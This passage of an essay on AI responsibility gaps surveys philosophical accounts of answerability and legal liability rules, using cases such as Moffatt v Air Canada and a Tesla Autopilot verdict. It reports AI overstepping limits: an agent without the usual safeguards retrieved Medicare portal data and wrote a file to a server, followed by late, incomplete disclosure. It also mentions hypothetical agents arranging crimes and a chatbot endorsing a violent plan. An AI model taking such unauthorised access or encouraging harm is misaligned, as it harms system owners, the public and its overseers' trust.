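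Kiener thinks that people can, however, make themselves *answerable*. Kiener (2025) treats taking responsibility as a possible normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another by communicating the intention to do so. Promising is the most familiar example. If I promise to help you move house, I owe you my help unless you release me. Similarly, if the developer's head of testing tells the claimant that she will answer for the wrongful stop, she then owes the claimant an explanation and some effort to prevent it from happening again. The claimant can insist on this or let it go. Kiener thinks this control matters because it gives the person harmed an active part in what happens next.

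Kiener restricts this power to people who helped to develop or use the system, because a passer-by who offered to answer for the wrongful stop would have nothing to explain, and the claimant might find the offer insulting.

If Kiener is right that harm from AI leaves many people answerable, the head of testing may owe an answer even before she offers to take responsibility. Her offer could still be useful, because nobody would have to pick one person arbitrarily from the many, and the claimant could deal with someone who has committed to seeing the matter through.

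### Parents and programmers

If taking responsibility is only a power, people are free not to use it. Goetze argues that computing professionals are morally *required* to take responsibility for harm their systems cause, even when they are not to blame for it.

Goetze considers four other solutions: legal liability, a new theory of moral responsibility, blaming the machine, and professional codes of conduct. Liability and codes may be good policy, but Goetze regards them as workarounds because they provide someone to hold accountable without explaining why it should be that person. A programmer who is given this burden only because she is well placed to do something may reasonably ask why it should be hers.

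Goetze's explanation starts from vicarious responsibility, where one person is responsible in some way for what another does. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap. We expect his parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only told him off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being a parent. Yet they didn't pour the gravy and may have brought him up well. Goetze holds that developers have a similar "moral entanglement" with their systems, which also entitles them to some credit when the systems do good.

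The gravy example is persuasive and relies on an existing practice, but it is harder to apply to software. A child usually has one or two parents, whereas hundreds of people may have worked on the benefits system, some of whom have since changed jobs. Parents also keep living with the child and can teach him to behave better. A developer that has sold its system may no longer be able to change it, so the agency that runs it every day may be more like the parents.

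If Goetze is right, a developer who dismisses the claimant's loss does something wrong, and the claimant can blame the developer for that. But this fault comes after the harm, so it doesn't give her anyone to blame for the harm itself, and Goetze's argument doesn't depend on its doing so.

### Sharing responsibility in a hospital

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023), Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby try to divide the burden between organisations. In their main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI tool with a better record classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with it before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

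Lang and colleagues argue that nobody is fully to blame for this, but that those involved should "responsibilize" the gap. Danaher's term means voluntarily taking on responsibility for something one isn't strictly to blame for. They divide the gap into four parts.

| Gap | What somebody needs to do | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee where the tool will make mistakes and prevent harm | Developers |
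| Explanatory | Tell the patient how the tool reached its result | Hospital and clinicians |
| Retrospective accountability | Make amends for harm already done | Hospital and clinicians |
| Corrective | Prevent the same mistake from happening again | Developers |

Lang and colleagues think these people should take responsibility because they chose an opaque tool, knowing that it would sometimes be wrong in ways they couldn't predict. They use Shlomo Cohen's concept of "forced supererogation". A supererogatory act goes beyond what duty requires, so a person who declines to perform one normally does nothing wrong. In forced cases, no option is merely acceptable. Taking responsibility is especially praiseworthy, while refusing is wrong but not blameworthy.

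This looks unfair to the radiologist, who was arguably right to trust the better judgment and now has to bear the burden of that decision. Lang and colleagues accept that morality is sometimes harsh in this way, but reply that sharing the burden makes it lighter.

Their argument also runs into difficulty if the hospital knowingly accepted the risk. Those who trace harm to the decision to deploy would say that the hospital was responsible all along, so it has no responsibility left to volunteer for. Lang and colleagues could answer that knowingly taking a reasonable risk creates a duty to respond to the harm without making anyone blameworthy for it. That is plausible, but it is then unclear why refusing to respond should be blameless. A hospital that knowingly took the risk and then ignored a bereaved family would seem to deserve blame.

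Some of the tasks may also be impossible. By Da Silva's conditions, there is no point in asking someone to fill a gap that they can't fill, and nobody can explain how a truly opaque tool reached a particular result. Lang and colleagues draft an apology in which the radiologist says that he relied on technology that rarely errs and is sorry to have failed in his duty to the patient. His explanation of why he acted as he did is worth hearing, but the patient's family may still want to know why the tool got it wrong.

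They also suggest that a person can take responsibility by saying "it was my fault" without believing it. Kiener's argument about blame counts against this, since saying it was your fault doesn't make it true. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* interprets their proposal as shared answerability, which avoids the problem. Under that interpretation, the radiologist can promise the family an honest account without confessing to something he didn't do.

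### Who would volunteer?

People have reasons to come forward and take responsibility. Doing so can comfort the person harmed, and Kiener thinks it may even be obligatory if the harm is severe and no one else can meaningfully do it. Lang and colleagues add that taking responsibility makes it permissible to use tools that benefit many patients.

People also have strong reasons to keep quiet. An apology may encourage a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues respond that a more accurate tool should reduce errors, and therefore overall legal risk. This might reassure the hospital's insurer, but it is less reassuring to a radiologist who has just apologised. In the benefits office, the person most likely to volunteer is a conscientious caseworker who already lies awake over her mistakes. The manager, who could change the quota, has more to lose by drawing attention to it. A purely voluntary system could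 therefore worsen moral overload.

The agency could instead make answering to claimants a condition of certain posts. Kiener thinks it is fairer to impose answerability this way than blame. A commander who accepts punishment in advance can't know what she will be punished for, and letting her refuse later would reopen the gap. Having to meet people and explain what happened is a much smaller burden. The agency should attach this duty to a post with the authority to change the quota or withdraw the system, which would keep responsibility in proportion to control. If the postholder had neither power, she would resemble the unpopular team member in Da Silva's example.

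### Can a practice create responsibility?

Whether taking responsibility could ever make a faultless person *blameworthy* depends on what makes someone responsible in the first place. Oimann and Tollon find that a dispute over this question underlies the debate about gaps. On response-independent theories, facts such as control determine who is responsible, and reactions such as resentment are at best a good guide to those facts. On response-dependent theories, such as Strawson's, those reactions are part of what makes someone responsible.

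If blame is fitting only because of such prior facts, no declaration or custom can create blameworthiness. On that view, an official who takes the blame for a faultless error is like an innocent person who confesses to a crime. But if our practices help to constitute responsibility, a declaration or custom might create it. Suppose that, over a generation, people came to resent agency heads for their systems' errors, and the heads came to accept this as part of the job. A response-dependence theorist could say that the heads had become responsible for those errors.

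The obvious danger is that any practice could justify itself. Oimann and Tollon give the example of a society that starts to hold young children morally responsible, which surely wouldn't make them so. Response-dependent theorists usually reply that a reaction must also be *fitting*, meaning that there is the right kind of reason for feeling it. They can then say that an office that always blamed its newest recruit would be making a mistake. But the same standard might rule out resenting the head of an agency who had taken every care. Response-dependence therefore allows a new practice to create responsibility, but doesn't guarantee that any particular practice does.

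Some positions fall in between. Oimann and Tollon recommend the work of Michael McKenna, who holds that being responsible and holding responsible depend on each other and neither is more basic. Vallor and Vierkant justify holding people responsible by its future effects. They might support requiring the head of the agency to face claimants because it would make her more careful, whether or not she deserved their anger.

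The dispute matters much less for explanations and repairs than for blame. Even someone who thinks no declaration can make the head of the agency blameworthy can agree that people take on obligations by promising. If she promises to find out what went wrong and put it right, she owes the claimant that much on either kind of theory. An apology is harder to classify. Kiener holds that a real apology admits responsibility, and that without responsibility an official can express only regret. If so, an official who did nothing wrong can give the claimant a real apology only if she can make herself responsible by answering for the harm.

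## Can the law close a gap?

A court can sometimes order someone to pay the claimant without deciding that anyone was to blame. But she might also want the law to deter other agencies from treating people as carelessly, force somebody to explain what happened, or express blame. Rules that are good at securing compensation often serve these other purposes poorly.

### Who pays for a wrongful stop?

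Under the law of negligence, the claimant must show that somebody owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and so caused her loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested testing for carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a wrongful stop costs a claimant £1,500 and one recommendation in twenty is wrong. Each unread recommendation carries an expected loss of £75. If a proper review costs the agency £10 and always finds the error, skipping it is careless under Hand's test.

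Under strict liability, the agency would have to pay for every wrongful stop, however careful it had been. It would still have a reason to review the files, since £10 is less than £75. If no sensible precaution would have caught an error, the claimant bears the loss under negligence, but the agency bears it under strict liability. Strict liability would therefore compensate her even in the careful version of the case.

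Either rule deters carelessness only if people sue, and people who are ill and behind on their rent may well not. If only one wronged claimant in ten sued, strict liability would cost the agency an average of £7.50 per file, so the agency would save money by skipping the £10 review.

An English court might not let them sue in negligence anyway. In the 1980s case *Jones v Department of Employment*, the Court of Appeal held that an official who wrongly refused a man unemployment benefit owed him no duty of care, because the man could appeal through the benefits system. A successful appeal should restore the missed payments, but it does not normally cover other losses caused by going without them.

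Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts, published a statement on how it expects English law to treat harm from AI. The statement is not binding, but judges are likely to consider it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the UKJT thinks nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who negligently misuses AI.

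This creates something like Matthias's gap within the law, because the agency may have to pay for a caseworker's careless mistake but not for the same mistake by a well-tested system. The rule also gives the claimant's lawyer a reason to look for fault in the caseworker, because the claimant has to prove that an employee did wrong to get money from the agency.

The UKJT's final statement offers a partial solution. Some organisations owe "non-delegable" duties, which they can't discharge by handing the work to someone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. An organisation that owes such a duty will probably be liable if AI causes the harm it had to prevent, even if using AI was not negligent. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* gives the example of an NHS trust, which can't escape liability by blaming a defective tool. If the benefits agency owed claimants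 a non-delegable duty, it would have to pay in the careful case too. But the UKJT's examples concern the safety of patients and employees, so a court might not extend the duty to people who have lost income.

Insurance can compensate injured people before anyone has settled who was at fault. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The benefits agency could similarly pay £75 per unread file into a fund for people whose payments wrongly stopped. A flat charge would give the agency little reason to be careful, so the charge should rise with the number of errors.

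| Rule | Does anyone have to be at fault? | Who would pay? | What else might the claimant get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Whoever was careless | A finding of fault, and evidence disclosed in the case |
| Vicarious liability | Yes, an employee | The agency | A finding that the employee did wrong |
| Non-delegable duty | No | The agency | A ruling that the agency failed in its duty to her |
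| Strict liability | No | The agency or the developer, depending on the rule | Perhaps some evidence, but no finding of fault |
| Insurance | No | The insurer or fund | Usually nothing |

### Several companies, one loss

When a developer, an agency, a manager and a caseworker each make a small mistake, each can argue that the claimant would have lost her money anyway. Normally she would have to prove that she would not have lost it without a particular defendant's mistake. English courts make a limited exception where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, though no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. The claimant then has to show only that a party's breach "materially contributed" to the damage. Courts already use this approach for some industrial diseases, and the UKJT sees no reason in principle why they could not use it for AI. It is a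 good remedy for accountability diffusion, because a party could no longer escape liability by arguing that the others' mistakes would have caused the loss anyway. It can't help in the careful case, where nobody breached a duty.

The most likely defendant in a supply chain depends partly on what the system does. According to Pinsent Masons, the UKJT thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. Matthias drew nearly the opposite conclusion from autonomy. However, Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports that the developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* concludes that negligence claims are more likely to reach the companies that build applications on those models and the organisations that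 deploy them. It calls these companies a "squeezed middle". In the benefits case, the integrator might be unable to persuade the agency to accept a disclaimer or the model's developer to share the cost.

Some rules may discourage the checking that prevents harm. The UKJT would treat a person as the publisher of an AI system's defamatory statement if they participated in or authorised its publication. A person who read the statement first is more likely to meet that test, so a company that checks its system's output could be more exposed to liability than one that doesn't. Not checking offers only limited protection, because a business that deliberately uses AI to publish statements is also more likely to count as a publisher. The maintainer whom the OpenClaw agent attacked could perhaps have sued the person running it on that basis, but he would first have had to find out who that person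 was.

Professionals may also feel pressure both to use AI and to avoid relying on it. The UKJT warns that they could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. The radiologist who deferred to a mistaken AI tool might therefore also have risked a lawsuit by ignoring it.

### Four pieces of legislation

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would still be excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely.

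These rules would greatly help a patient injured by a diagnostic tool but do little for the benefits claimant. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover lost income on its own, so she would have a claim only if losing the money had made her ill.

The directive also allows a defence much like the excuse Matthias's programmer gives. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence would not protect a developer who knew that one recommendation in twenty was wrong, though a court would still have to decide whether that error rate made the system defective.

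A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over carelessness. If the person suing proved that a company had breached certain duties, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission has withdrawn the proposal, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, so the benefits claimant would have to rely on her own country's law.

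The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but, as SCL points out, doesn't deal with private liability for the harm they cause. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the organisations that use them must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A ninety-second quota would be hard to reconcile with these duties. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for systems like this one.

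Regulators can fine an organisation that breaks these rules, which may deter violations, but the claimant doesn't receive the money. More usefully for her, the Act gives her a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision like hers and of the decision's main elements. An agency could comply by telling her that the system scored her as likely to have recovered and that a caseworker agreed. She might still not know why either of them discounted her consultant's letter.

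California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and Matthias relied on the second of these arguments. AB 316 also doesn't create strict liability, so claimants still have to prove whatever their kind of lawsuit normally requires.

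### An airline and a car maker in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to blame its chatbot, suggesting that it was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within ninety days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

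The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Legal IT Insider reports that the UKJT takes a similar view of businesses whose chatbots give false information.

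The decision doesn't bind other courts, and people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist can easily explain the case. The airline was careless in an ordinary way, since it chose to offer customers a chatbot and could have checked what the chatbot told them about fares. Moffatt got compensation and a finding that the airline was at fault, but little explanation, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

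Dividing fault is harder when a person was meant to be watching the machine. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot feature on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran past the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it, and the crash killed her and seriously injured him. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

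The jury put the compensation at about $129 million, and Tesla's third of that was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing its total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The percentages add up to 100 because a court has to divide the compensatory damages, so they are not evidence for Tibebu and Shemtaga's completeness axiom. The jurors assigned Tesla the smaller share of fault but still imposed severe punitive damages on it, which suggests that they didn't divide blame in the same way.

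The verdict also shows that a careless driver does not have to take all the blame. After the crash in Tempe, only the safety driver faced criminal charges. In *Benavides*, the victims could take the company to trial without waiting for a prosecutor. They also got some explanation during the case. According to the Associated Press, they accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the seconds before the crash, and Tesla, when shown the data, said it had made an honest mistake. But a claimant who has lost two months' rent could hardly afford a lawsuit on that scale.

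### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in June 2026 tested the law on a more autonomous system. OpenAI had asked one of its internal AI agents, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then retrieved some from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

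OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI explained the incident late and incompletely. In its email, the company said that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Outsiders soon disputed what had happened. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's own code directed visitors to an unprotected address, so the agent may not have needed to break in. OpenAI's email also described the agent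 reading internal program files and creating a test file on the server, which sounds like more than following a link. Outsiders would need the agent's logs to check, and neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin's report appeared.

OpenAI apologised more than once. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's admission that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish investigating. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament before a committee on AI, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI therefore had to face a forum much like the ones Bovens describes, but Kwon's apology doesn't reveal who decided to give an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet.

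No fine or compensation appears to have followed. Patients may have had little to claim for, since the prime minister said no personal details had been obtained. The government had to investigate the breach, secure the portal and review its own response, presumably at public expense.

It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Blaine Hattie, who calls AI agents "a poor fit" for the offence of unauthorised access to data. An agent has no legal personality, so it can't have the required intention or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had that intention or knowledge, which is very difficult if they neither directed nor foresaw what it did. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*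 (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. If he is right, the company was careless, and people can blame it for that even if the available criminal offence requires intention. Königs would then say that there is no responsibility gap.

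Australia may change its law to match. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. One of its 18 recommendations is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, which would give the government an explanation without anyone having to sue. Another is to explore protections for companies that report early. These could encourage companies to be frank, much as Toyota's workers reported more problems once they no longer feared punishment, but they might also spare some companies blame they deserve.

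The review also asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, for a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its AI model. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone had a guilty intention. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would assign blame as well as deter, because it would punish the company for its own omission. A company that had taken every reasonable step would not be guilty, so the offence would not cover the kind of case Matthias describes. The prime minister did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have been illegal under the new laws, which the government plans to introduce in 2027.

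### Crimes that nobody intended

Intention is an even bigger obstacle when an AI agent works through people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers agents that hire people on online job platforms to do physical tasks. One person might collect a key and another might drive a van, without either knowing they were helping with a burglary. If the user gave the agent a lawful goal and the agent itself chose the burglary, none of the humans involved would have intended the crime.

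Krook compares this with the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot about his plan, and it had called the plan "very wise". In English law, a person who intentionally encourages a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it, and a few words may be enough. Krook thinks a human who had written the chatbot's messages would probably have been convicted, but only Chail was punished.

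Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the comparison with a human an anthropomorphic mistake. We can still ask whether the company that offered the chatbot took enough care, but Krook notes that the judge did not focus on that question.

Krook proposes strict liability for users, and for the people agents hire, where the risk is common knowledge. Developers would face strict liability offences for harm to the public, and anyone who knowingly bypassed an agent's safeguards would commit an offence that requires intention. Strict liability offences might deter people, but they can't close Danaher's retribution gap, because a person convicted without fault doesn't deserve the punishment. They could also create moral crumple zones, because the police would find it much easier to catch the van driver than an anonymous user or a foreign developer.

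### Suing the agent itself

If an AI agent were a legal person, a claimant could sue it directly. Krook finds it impractical to make agents criminally responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, makes the more modest proposal that a legislature could solve a particular problem by giving an agent only the relevant rights and duties, such as the ability to be sued. The legislature would not have to give the agent a vote or decide whether it is conscious.

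*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that this is most useful for agents without an owner. Suppose somebody builds an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, and the builder then dies. Years later, the agent causes harm. Its code may have come from volunteers around the world, so there is nobody obvious to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem, because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owners don't come forward to satisfy the claim, sell it to pay the people it harmed. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or the registration it would need to do business lawfully.

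For agents that do have owners, the paper suggests a fund based on the Roman *peculium*, money that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. An AI agent might similarly need registered capital or insurance before it could operate.

One objection is that owners could use their agents to avoid liability. Intelligibberish's *The Accountability Gap* (2026) quotes a critic, Schiavi, who warns of "a new class of actors whose harms are everyone's problem but nobody's fault". The cap on the fund makes this a real danger. Suppose the benefits agency registers its system as a legal person with £100,000. If the system wrongly stops fourteen payments a day and each mistake costs £1,500, the daily damage is £21,000 and the fund runs out on the fifth day. Everyone harmed after that gets nothing if there is a cap. Without the cap, the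 agency could still be liable for the rest, and the fund would just ensure that some money was available.

Personhood would also revive the argument Air Canada lost. If the chatbot had been a separate legal entity, the airline might have told Moffatt to sue the chatbot. A legislature could prevent this by keeping the owner liable whenever the agent is.

A simpler rule would require every agent to have an identifiable human or corporate owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* rejects this as insufficient because owners die or conceal themselves, and owners who can be found may argue that they didn't control or foresee what the agent did. Strict liability would deal with the second problem without creating a new legal person. The first is more serious, but the paper's personhood scheme relies on the companies that run large AI models to check each agent's credentials and refuse service to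 those under sanction. Those companies could just as well refuse service to any agent without a living owner or a valid insurance policy.

Some agents would get past both kinds of check, because anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are free to download. Personhood would at least let a court act against such an agent's assets once somebody found them. Those assets could compensate the people it harmed, and shutting the agent down would prevent more harm. According to the paper, punishing an AI might also satisfy people's wish for justice. But if a careless developer had not been caught, the agent would be a scapegoat.
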